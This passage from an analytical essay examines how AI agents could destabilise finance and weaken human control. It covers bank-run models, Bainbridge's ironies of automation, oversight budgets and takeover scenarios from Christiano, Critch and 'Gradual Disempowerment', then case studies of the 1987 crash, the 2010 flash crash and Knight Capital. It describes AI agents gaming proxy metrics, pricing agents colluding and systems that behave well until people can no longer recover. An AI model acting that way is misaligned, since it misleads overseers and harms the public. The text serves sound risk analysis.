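Barr's warning that AI agents could compress a bank run into minutes is a useful test of these ideas because economists have a standard model of runs, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. It explains how a sound bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to.

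Suppose 100 people each deposit £100 in a bank, which lends out the whole £10,000. The bank gets back one and a half times what it lent if it waits for the loans to mature, but only what it lent if it sells them early. It promises £110 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left at the end among those who waited. Twenty people always need their money early. The bank pays them £2,200, and the remaining £7,800 grows to £11,700. Each of the other 80 people gets about £146, so they are better off waiting.

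But suppose one of the 80 expects everybody else to withdraw. The bank can pay 90 people in full and one in part before it runs out of money, so anyone who waits gets nothing. She should withdraw too, and so should anyone else who expects the same. With these numbers, waiting stops being worthwhile once 73 people withdraw. Both outcomes are stable, and which one happens depends on what depositors expect.

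The model does not specify how quickly people withdraw, so the same run could happen by post over a fortnight. Speed matters because it can reduce what the bank gets for its loans, which makes the bank easier to bring down as well as bringing it down sooner. A bank with a week to act might find buyers at full value or borrow from the central bank, but with ten minutes it might have to accept 80p in the pound. At that price, the tipping point falls from 73 withdrawals to 42. Since 20 people withdraw anyway, the number of extra withdrawals needed to make a run worthwhile falls from 53 to 22.

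Agents with similar beliefs can start a run by making the same mistake. Suppose the 80 patient depositors use agents, and a false rumour gives each agent a 5% chance of wrongly rating the bank unsafe and withdrawing. If the agents err independently, about four withdraw. The chance that at least 22 withdraw is less than one in a billion, so the bank survives even if it has only minutes to sell its loans. If all 80 agents use the same model and make the same mistake, one false rumour in 20 causes a run that empties the bank without outside help, whether the withdrawals take minutes or days. The central bank can help only if the withdrawals are slow enough to give it time to act.

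In practice, the two effects can merge. If agents can see other people's withdrawals immediately, four mistaken withdrawals may lead the next ten agents to withdraw, so the errors are no longer independent.

Barr's warning rests on both the speed and the similarity of customers' agents, and the model supports it if those agents are as similar as he supposed. A run in minutes would also require payment systems that let large sums leave at once, and agents permitted to move money without asking the customer each time.

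The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a partial precedent. BTC-ECHO notes that mobile banking and social media greatly accelerated withdrawals, but people made the decisions to withdraw. The episode is good evidence that faster communication speeds up runs, but it provides little evidence about whether software would start more of them.

Agents might also move money when nobody is afraid. BTC-ECHO's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten* describes a scenario that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calls an "agentic bank run". American current accounts pay about 0.1% interest, while some newer competitors pay 3% to 5%. On $10,000, the difference is several hundred dollars a year. Many people forgo it because moving money back and forth is a nuisance, but an agent would do that for them.

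A customer would gain by moving even if everyone else stayed, so this is not a run in Diamond and Dybvig's sense. The bank can keep her deposit by paying more interest, although that cuts into its profits. Deposit insurance, the usual protection against runs, removes the reason to panic because an insured customer gets her money back even if the bank fails, but it gives her no reason to turn down a better rate. If enough customers left for better rates, uninsured depositors might begin to worry about the bank, and an ordinary run could follow. BTC-ECHO puts the number of agents recently active on the x402 payment system at about 69,000, which is still small.

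### Whether it matters that AI decides

Jon Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, believes AI differs from earlier financial technology because it makes decisions rather than informing the people who make them. In *AI and stability*, he writes that a bank in a crisis can either stay, by holding its assets or buying more, or run, by selling assets and calling in loans. After a small shock, staying is profitable, so AI systems at many banks quickly choose to stay, and their purchases stop the fall in prices. After a shock large enough to threaten bankruptcy, the first bank to sell loses least, so all the systems sell as fast as they can. A crisis that once took weeks might then take hours.

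This can happen even when the systems work as intended. In his slides *AI and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson (2024) points out that an AI system whose goal is to keep its bank from failing would amplify fire sales and runs by pursuing that goal. He adds that crises are rare, about one in 43 years, so nearly all the available data come from calmer times. Even models from different developers may therefore all have learned little about crises. Danielsson also expects three vendors to dominate financial analytics, each with a near-monopoly in its own area. Regulators that buy from these vendors too may overlook the same weaknesses as the banks.

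The selling loop shows why this would be hard to detect in advance. Suppose that after small shocks, each 1% fall prompts net purchases that reverse half of it, so that *k* is −0.5. A 2% shock then shrinks to 1.3%. If *k* jumps to 0.75 after large shocks, a 6% shock grows to 24%. For years such a market would look calmer than the one it replaced, and regulators could learn very little from its record about the next large shock.

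In the speech *Remarks On Artificial Intelligence In Finance*, Nellie Liang (2024), then a senior US Treasury official, raised the opposing question of whether new AI models are fundamentally distinct from existing technology, or whether firms will use them so differently that current rules no longer suffice. Danielsson's contrast between informing and deciding is too sharp for finance, where programs with fixed rules have traded without human approval for decades. The more important change is probably that an AI agent chooses how to reach a goal, so nobody can read its selling rule beforehand.

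Danielsson's conclusion depends on the systems being similar at least as much as on their being autonomous. Autonomous systems with different goals, data and debts need not all sell together, and human managers might if they all followed the same rulebook. Danielsson thinks people vary more than AI systems and are therefore more likely to steady a market after an unforeseen shock. Experiments can test this claim. His argument is mostly about the future. According to Infobae, Barr said in November 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody was yet using generative AI to trade autonomously on a large scale.

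### How automation can steady a market

People caused crashes and bank runs long before computers existed, so automation could also make them rarer. Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, said in *A Policymaker’s View Of Financial Stability* (2025) that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability.

AI could make markets less fragile by making trading strategies more diverse. If it makes research cheap, small funds that used to copy the large ones can develop their own strategies, and when one fund sells, another will more often be buying. This works only if the funds differ in what makes them trade, such as their data, models or how long they intend to hold an asset. A thousand funds that each write their own instructions to the same language model may not differ enough. Even funds with very different strategies can end up selling at the same time in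 a crisis if they have all borrowed and their lenders want the money back on the same day.

Automation could also speed up arbitrage, in which traders profit from mispricing and so reduce it, for example by buying an asset when its price falls below what it is worth. If each 1% fall attracts purchases that raise the price by *m*%, the total fall becomes *s*/(1 − *k* + *m*). With *k* at 0.9, an *m* of 0.4 cuts the fall after a 2% shock from 20% to 4%.

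Those buyers need a sound estimate of the asset's value, and money that nobody can demand back if the price falls further before it recovers. They also have to act as fast as the sellers. A person who takes an hour to decide cannot help in a fall that lasts 30 seconds, so once selling is automatic, some of the buying probably has to be automatic too. And the buyers cannot use the same model as the sellers, because a signal that makes one group sell would make the other stop buying, and *m* would drop towards zero as *k* rose.

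## Theory: how people can lose control of automated systems

When software does both the buying and the selling, the people in charge mostly watch, and take over if something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this can be harder than doing the work by hand. She wrote that designers of industrial control rooms automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator every task they couldn't work out how to automate, and those tasks are often the hardest.

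The operator now has to monitor the plant and, in an emergency, run it. People are bad at monitoring something that hardly ever fails. Bainbridge cited laboratory research in which even highly motivated people could not pay proper attention to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.

Running the plant takes skills that fade without practice, and knowledge that people gain only by acting and seeing the results. It also takes an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over because of an alarm doesn't have that time.

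A bank's cash desk could have the same problem. Suppose software moves money between the bank's accounts so that every payment goes out on time. It may well fail on a day when markets are behaving strangely, and an employee will then need to know which lenders still lend at four in the afternoon and which bonds the bank has already pledged. An employee who has spent three years only checking that the software was running would have to find out what anyone doing the job every day would already know.

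The first supervisors of an automated system have often done the job by hand, so they can still take over, but their successors have never done it themselves. A firm that judges its human supervision by the first few years will therefore overestimate how well people can take over later.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely intervene. A manager whose system has failed once in five years will find that budget hard to defend. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator, though unforeseen faults can't be simulated. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed three fields that rely heavily on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable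 but the ironies remained. Both papers rely on cases, whereas experiments have measured how much skill people lose and how readily they accept a wrong recommendation.

### An oversight budget

Even skilled supervisors can run out of time to review an automated system's decisions. Suppose a lender's system makes 10,000 credit decisions a day and a proper review of one takes five minutes. Five reviewers working eight hours a day could review 480 decisions, or 4.8% of the total. Reviewing all of them would take more than a hundred people.

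Checking a random 4.8% of decisions is a reasonable way to learn that the system has a fault, but it does little to protect any particular applicant. If 100 of the day's decisions are wrong, the reviewers will find about five of them. They have a good chance of discovering a fault that keeps recurring. If a software update makes the system misread ten applications a day, the chance that at least one of them turns up in the sample is 39% on the first day and 91% by the end of the fifth. By then the lender has made 50 bad decisions. It can reopen the refusals, but it may struggle to get back money it has already paid out.

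If the lender grows tenfold and keeps the same five reviewers, they can check only 0.48% of decisions. Their manager might respond by asking for 2,000 reviews a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. At the original volume, that quota would raise nominal coverage from 4.8% to 20%.

### When checking costs more than doing

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) In its model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result cannot fall in the same way because it depends on human time and experience. Once machines can do almost any measurable task cheaply, the scarce resource is people's capacity to check the results and take responsibility for them. The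 paper predicts that profits will go to those who supply what is still scarce, such as reliable data for checking results or insurance against bad ones.

A hypothetical example shows the pressure this puts on a lender. Suppose an automated loan decision costs £20 and having a person check it costs another £10. The cost of the automated decision halves every year, while the cost of the check stays the same. After four years, the total has fallen from £30 to £11.25, and the check makes up 89% of it. The lender could then cut its cost to £1.25 per decision by skipping the check.

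Whether a £10 check on each decision is worth making depends on how often the system errs and how much its errors cost. Suppose a wrong decision costs the lender £500 and a check catches every mistake. If the system errs 3% of the time, unchecked errors cost the lender an average of £15 per decision, so checking saves money. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, they cost only £2.50, and the lender does better to stop checking. But if each mistake also costs the borrower £3,000, errors at that lower rate cost the two of them an average of £17.50 per decision. The check is then still worth making, but the lender has no commercial reason to make it. A law that made the lender pay the borrower's losses would give it one.

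*Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends a "sandwich", in which people state what they want, machines carry it out, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. It also calls for heavy investment in tools for observing what systems do.

The argument depends on the doubtful premise that automated work will remain hard to check. Some work is far easier to check than to do, and software can match a million payments against a ledger in minutes. But no amount of staff time today can reveal whether a borrower will repay a 25-year mortgage. How quickly checking gets easier is an empirical question, and the answer varies by task, so the argument is stronger for lending and investment than for routine payments.

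### Principals and agents

Economists had a theory of delegation long before AI. In a principal–agent problem, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims differ from the principal's or who knows things the principal does not. The agent in this older sense is usually a person. For example, Nick Leeson, a trader for Barings Bank in Singapore, hid his losses in an error account until 1995, when they reached £827 million and ruined the bank. He could do this partly because he also ran the office that settled his trades. Barings had the right to inspect his books, but its managers relied on records that he controlled.

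An AI agent can produce misleadingly good results without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose a lender wants borrowers who will repay over five years, but tells an agent to maximise the share of loans that borrowers keep up with in the first year. The agent may favour loans with low payments for 12 months and a steep rise afterwards. The first-year figures will then look excellent, even if borrowers default later.

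Jonathan Hall discussed this theory in *Principals and Agents*, a speech the Bank of England published on 11 November 2026. Hall was an outgoing external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. According to Legal 500, he used three case studies to argue that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation" but that neither delegation nor misalignment between principal and agent is new. He stressed governance, transparency, accountability and AI agents' compliance with existing rules, and did not advocate new regulations.

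*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity, the ready supply of buyers and sellers. He had raised some of these concerns in *Monsters In The Deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech about "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous systems that their own traders might not fully understand. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that he said then that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) records that he told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point.

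The comparison with human agents is useful because it suggests remedies. After Barings, the obvious one was to separate trading from record-keeping, and a bank should likewise not let a trading agent write the records staff use to judge it. Other remedies work less well because an AI agent has no bonus or licence to lose. However, a bank can test an AI agent on thousands of simulated trading days before using it, which would be impractical with an employee. Such tests are less informative if the agent behaves differently each time. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November 2026 that developers struggle to make their models controllable, precise, explainable and replicable, CNA reported.

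If two firms' pricing agents learn to collude by keeping prices high, each agent serves its own firm well but harms the public. Closer supervision by the firms would only confirm that profits are up, so regulators have to look for this kind of harm themselves.

Other British officials are less sure that existing rules are adequate. Breeden said in June that the Bank's frameworks did not anticipate autonomous agents. CNA described this as a potential shift, since the Bank had considered those frameworks sufficient for years. Nikhil Rathi, head of the FCA, told Parliament in October that the regulator was not yet asking for new powers over AI. But Legal 500 reports that he thinks the boundary of regulation may eventually have to move, because tools that give general information rather than individual recommendations fall outside it. In November, the Financial Policy Committee examined what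 happens when many agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Hall's position is most convincing when the harm can be traced to a regulated firm that deployed an agent. It is less convincing when fifty agents all sell at once and each complies with every rule, because nobody may be responsible for the combined result even if a supervisor requires each firm to account for its own agent.

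### From single firms to a whole economy

Some writers on AI risk think that many reasonable acts of delegation could eventually cost people control of the economy altogether. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, gave an early version in *What failure looks like* (2019). He considered it unlikely that AI would cause a catastrophe by suddenly seizing power. The first half of Christiano's essay describes a slower failure, with roughly these steps:

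1. Machine learning is better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly than goals they can't.
2. Institutions therefore direct AI systems towards measurable stand-ins, such as profit or reported crime.
3. A powerful enough system finds ways to improve the measure without improving what it stands for, for instance by discouraging people from reporting crimes.
4. People find this harder and harder to correct, because much of their information comes from systems with similar goals.

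People's real aims would then have less and less influence on events, even as the official figures improved. The third step can happen without AI. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, for example, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. But journalists and regulators eventually exposed the practice, using information that the bank did not control. Christiano's argument depends on such independent sources disappearing, and the essay describes how this could happen but does not measure it.

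The second half of the essay also assumes that training could produce some AI systems that try to gain influence. These systems would behave well as long as good behaviour helped them keep that influence. Their incentive would change once people relied on automation too heavily to recover from many systems failing together. A war or a large cyberattack might then set off a breakdown that nobody could reverse.

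Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, emphasizes competition. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In one, companies adopt software that recommends better management decisions. The companies that follow its advice most closely outgrow their rivals, then automate whole departments and later the chief executive. They trade more and more with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies. Regulators can no longer follow what the web is doing, and it gradually uses up resources that people need to live.

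A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that leads to much the same result whichever firms take part. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that market structure accounts for the outcome better than individual firms' choices do. Gilbert would therefore ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation applies and whether unions exist.

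How soon a production web could matter depends on how much faster it grows than the rest of the economy. Suppose automated firms make up 1% of an economy and the other firms grow by 2% a year. The automated firms would take about 61 years to make up half of the economy if they grew by 10% a year, and about 19 years if they grew by 30%. Critch's story is a possible scenario rather than a forecast, because it doesn't give growth rates.

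Companies in such a market can all end up worse off even when each makes a sensible decision for itself. Suppose ten freight companies each employ dispatchers to assign lorries to loads, and each could save £3 million a year by using software instead. Each company that dismisses its dispatchers shrinks the pool of people who could keep goods moving if the software failed, which costs each of the ten companies an average of £0.5 million a year. A company that automates comes out £2.5 million ahead whatever the others do, because it saves £3 million and bears only £0.5 million of the harm it causes. But if all ten automate, each saves £3 million and loses £5 million, leaving it £2 million a year worse off than if none had.

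A company that went back to human dispatchers alone would give up its £3 million saving to avoid £0.5 million of harm. It would also have to train new dispatchers while charging more than its rivals. The companies would gain only by going back together, which becomes more expensive as the old dispatchers retire. But if the shared harm were £0.2 million instead of £0.5 million, automation would leave each company £1 million better off.

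Competitors can rarely reverse course together unless a government makes them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions whether governments would keep doing so. People influence an economy or a state partly through deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and partly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles a few at a time, institutions have less reason to serve the people they no longer need. Automated firms could then use their wealth to sway politics and culture, and a weakened electorate would find it harder to restrain those firms. People could lose their influence permanently without any AI system having planned it.

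These arguments share several premises that researchers could test.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Firms that delegate more outgrow their rivals | Growth and survival of similar firms with different levels of automation |
| Unchecked automation pays despite its errors | The cost of errors, and who bears it |
| People lose the ability to take the work back | Timed drills without the system, and studies of supervisors |
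| States neglect people whose work and taxes they do not need | Countries whose governments live on oil revenue |

Whether people have lost something of value when a measure drifts from its purpose is partly a moral question. Forecasts about systems that nobody has built can't be tested directly.

### Objections and replies

Christiano objected to Critch's story. He argued that a fully automated firm that does what its shareholders want could also join the production web and produce as efficiently as the other firms. Its profits would still belong to the shareholders, and he asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against their interests. If the firms serve their owners, the owners can spend the profits on food and clean water, so competition alone would not cause the catastrophe Critch describes.

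The example of the freight companies suggests a partial reply. Every shareholder may want the shared harm to stop, but each firm causes only a tenth of it and would lose by stopping alone. A firm that pays its profits to shareholders may also grow more slowly than one that reinvests them all. Many people own no shares, so they would have to rely on wages, which automation may reduce, or on the state.

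The state has strong tools for controlling automated firms. One is restricting their payments, since a firm that cannot make payments will find it hard to buy electricity. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, suggests that regulators might require the registration of digital wallets controlled by AI agents, cap what those wallets can spend, and prepare powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. The post calls this approach "reversible unhobbling", which means giving AI systems access to tools in a form that people can later withdraw.

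A government's legal power to cut off a firm is less useful once hospitals and supermarkets depend on that firm. If the government has never rehearsed managing without the firm, it may threaten to cut it off but not dare to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that the government may lose the will to act as well as the means.

Evidence from oil-rich countries on that last point is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found that becoming more reliant on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But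 oil money is an imperfect analogy for AI because it never replaced the soldiers and officials who carry out a government's orders.

Another objection is that firms drop automation that fails. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) argues that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, which gives companies their own reasons to control it. The American property company Zillow, for example, used an algorithm to help set its offers for houses, paid too much for thousands of them, and wrote down their value by $304 million in one quarter of 2021. It then closed its home-buying business.

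But Zillow bore the loss itself, saw it within months, and could stop because other people still bought and sold houses the usual way. Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, Robodebt, continued for years while claimants bore much of the harm. Market discipline probably works well for mistakes like Zillow's. It is weakest when losses fall on outsiders, when they take years to appear, or when nobody is left who can do the work.

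AI could also enlarge the oversight budget. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, describes real-time failure detection, in which automated monitors watch an agent as it acts and either stop it or call a person. Suppose the lender with 10,000 daily decisions adds a checker that flags 90% of the 100 wrong ones and 5% of the 9,900 sound ones. The reviewers have time to examine 480 of the resulting 585 alerts. If they recognise every error they examine, they will catch about 74 wrong decisions a day, compared with five when they picked cases at random.

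This large gain undermines the assumption that human hours must limit verification. But adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes, and checkers built on one model may miss the same errors, just as lenders that rent the same credit model do. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that this kind of shared failure looks exactly like successful confirmation, since every checker reaches the same answer with high confidence.

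The lender can look for shared blind spots by reviewing some decisions that raised no alert. With one checker, 9,415 decisions a day raise no alert, and ten of those are errors. If reviewers examine 80 of these decisions at random each day, they have about an 82% chance of finding at least one error within 20 working days. This leaves only 400 reviews a day for alerts, so they catch about 62 flagged errors a day instead of 74. A manager who judges the reviewers by the number of errors they catch will want to stop the random checks.

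## Case reports: automated financial markets

Exchanges record every order and trade, so investigators can reconstruct a market crash in more detail than almost any other economic failure. They have reconstructed crashes in American shares, government bonds and sterling, and data companies have reconstructed one in cryptocurrency. Nearly all the programs involved followed fixed rules, and the people in charge had between a few minutes and several days to react.

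### October 1987: selling by formula

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 31% between the close of trading on 13 October 1987 and the close on Monday 19 October. It fell by 22.6% on that Monday alone, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash. President Reagan asked a group led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady to find out why. The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) concluded that a strategy called portfolio insurance played a large role.

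Pension funds used portfolio insurance to limit their losses in a falling market while still profiting from a rising one. A computer model calculated how much of a fund should be in shares at each level of the market, and the fund sold shares as prices fell. No insurer promised to cover losses. Suppose a fund has $100 million and never wants to have less than $90 million. In a simplified version of the strategy, it holds shares worth five times its margin above that floor. The margin is $10 million, so the fund starts with $50 million in shares and $50 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund is worth $95 million and its margin has halved. It should now hold $25 million in shares but still has $45 million, so it has to sell $20 million, about a fifth of the fund.

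Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows an index of shares, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling the shares themselves. Some had no authority to trade their clients' shares. The insurers' sales pushed the price of futures below the value of the shares. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the selling to the New York Stock Exchange.

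The fall began with news on the Wednesday morning that the trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected and that members of Congress were moving to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close, the Dow had lost about 10%. Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, written by a former member of the task force's staff, puts the value of shares protected this way at $60 billion to $90 billion. As in the example, a 10% fall required sales of about a fifth of that, or at least $12 billion. The insurers had sold less than $4 billion by the weekend, and other traders could guess that more sales were coming.

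On Monday, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Hedge funds and others sold in anticipation, which lowered prices, so the insurers had to sell more. After midday, arbitrageurs could no longer use the exchange's automated order system, so futures and share prices diverged and both markets nearly went into free fall. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each fund had assumed that it would find buyers when it needed them, which was reasonable for one fund but not for all at once. Some had bought extra shares during the preceding boom because they thought they could sell in time.

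People had time to respond. The Federal Reserve announced before trading opened on Tuesday that it would supply money to the financial system. No clearing house or major firm defaulted.

The economist Richard Roll doubted that portfolio insurance was the main cause of the October 1987 crash. His *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) compared 23 national markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20%. In local currency, only four fell by less than the American market, where portfolio insurance was most popular. The five markets with widespread computer-directed trading fell by about 21% on average, and the others by about 28%. McGraw Hill's *Two mysterious crashes* reprints some of Roll's figures in dollars, which show almost the same fall in Britain (22.1%) as in the United States (21.6%). Roll argued in *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for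 regulatory policies* that such similar falls cast doubt on any explanation specific to one country.

Roll also pointed out that several Asian markets fell on Monday before New York opened. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Asian investors already knew that New York had lost a tenth of its value the week before. Baigent and Massaro (2005) argue instead, in *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash*, that only portfolio insurance can plausibly explain the order and size of the events. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the amounts traded. About $21 billion of shares changed hands in New York on the Monday, so the three big insurers made roughly a tenth of the sales there. American portfolio insurance probably didn't cause a worldwide fall, but Roll's comparison doesn't rule out that it made Monday's fall in New York much faster and deeper.

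### 6 May 2010: the flash crash

By 2010, computers both placed and matched most orders in American markets. On the afternoon of 6 May that year, share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. They published their joint findings nearly five months later, on 30 September, as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

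The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000. Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day, and there were already fewer offers to buy than usual.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
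| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second), arbitrageurs and others buy what the program sells |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders start to sell the contracts they have accumulated, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
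| 2:45:28 | Standing offers to buy cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to rise |
| 2:40–3:00 | Investors make over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back almost to its earlier price |

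The fund company had set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume normally makes sense because a busy market can absorb more, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If rapid resale raises the volume to 80,000, it sells 7,200, even though no new buyers have arrived. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes of falling prices.

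The same company had made a sale of this size before, using some manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The two days differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the size of the sale alone did not cause the crash.

A second crisis developed in individual shares while the futures were recovering. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could check the data. Some firms resumed trading at worse prices, and others stayed out. Customers' stop-loss orders, which become sell orders once a price falls to a chosen level, then reached markets with almost no genuine offers to buy. Some were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids that dealers post without expecting anyone to accept them, and shares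 in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded at one cent.

A Chicago Mercantile Exchange rule triggered the five-second pause in futures. If a chain of stop-loss orders was about to move the E-mini by more than six index points, the exchange's computer stopped matching orders, though traders could still enter, change or cancel them. The exchange then reopened with a single-price auction, as it did every morning. Any buyers who returned within those five seconds were probably using programs too.

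The timing suggests that the pause ended the fall, but one case cannot prove it. The fund company's program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts as prices rose, so prices could recover despite large sales once there were buyers again.

### Disputes over the cause

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the 2010 flash crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this with records of E-mini trades that identified the account on each side. They identified accounts that had traded often in the three days before the crash without building up large positions, and classified the most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

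The 2014 revision of "The Flash Crash: The Impact of High Frequency Trading on an Electronic Market" concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the 2010 crash but had contributed to it. When only a few contracts are left at the best price, the fastest programs take them, and slower traders have to accept a worse price. On a calm day, this costs slower traders a little and pushes prices in no particular direction. When nearly everyone is selling, it makes prices fall faster, and the cost may lead market makers to hold smaller positions. The researchers couldn't measure that cost directly because the CFTC had shut off academic access to the data after their first results.

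The version that Kirilenko and colleagues published in 2017 has a more cautious conclusion. High-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices during the crash as they had on the three days before, whereas ordinary market makers changed their behaviour. The combined net holdings of both groups never exceeded 6,000 contracts, or 8% of what the fund company wanted to sell, so the high-frequency programs' usual trading was not enough to absorb the sale. Nobody was required to hold more, because the E-mini had no traders with a duty to keep buying.

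Analysts also disagree about how the large seller traded. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Nanex, a market data company, believed the seller's program only posted offers to sell and never accepted other traders' offers to buy. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which accept the best available price immediately. If Nanex were right, other sellers would have done more to drive prices down.

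In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program kept large offers to sell slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. On 6 May 2010, these offers were at times worth about $200 million and made up more than a fifth of the visible offers to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, and a judge later sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

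Sarao's guilt does not establish that he caused the crash. The CFTC alleged only that he contributed to an imbalance between offers to buy and sell that was one of the conditions for the crash. His false offers to sell could well have frightened buyers away before the fund company started selling. But he switched his program off at about 2:40, minutes before the steepest part of the fall, and had used similar methods on many days when nothing unusual happened. At most, he probably made a fragile market slightly more fragile.

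### 1 August 2012: Knight Capital

The programs in the flash crash largely worked as designed, but two years later a malfunction ruined Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traced the fault back nine years.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, included a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight's engineers moved the counter to another part of SMARS without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

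In July 2012, Knight Capital wrote new code for a trading scheme that the New York Stock Exchange would open on 1 August. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight intended to delete. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS, Knight's order router. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

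From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 per order.

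Senior staff saw almost immediately that something was wrong. The unwanted shares were piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, which the account passed in about one second if the positions grew at a steady rate. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones were coming from.

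Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a software fault. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the technicians made things worse because they misunderstood the state of the system. Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect the system from the market.

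By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors lost money from these moves and some gained.

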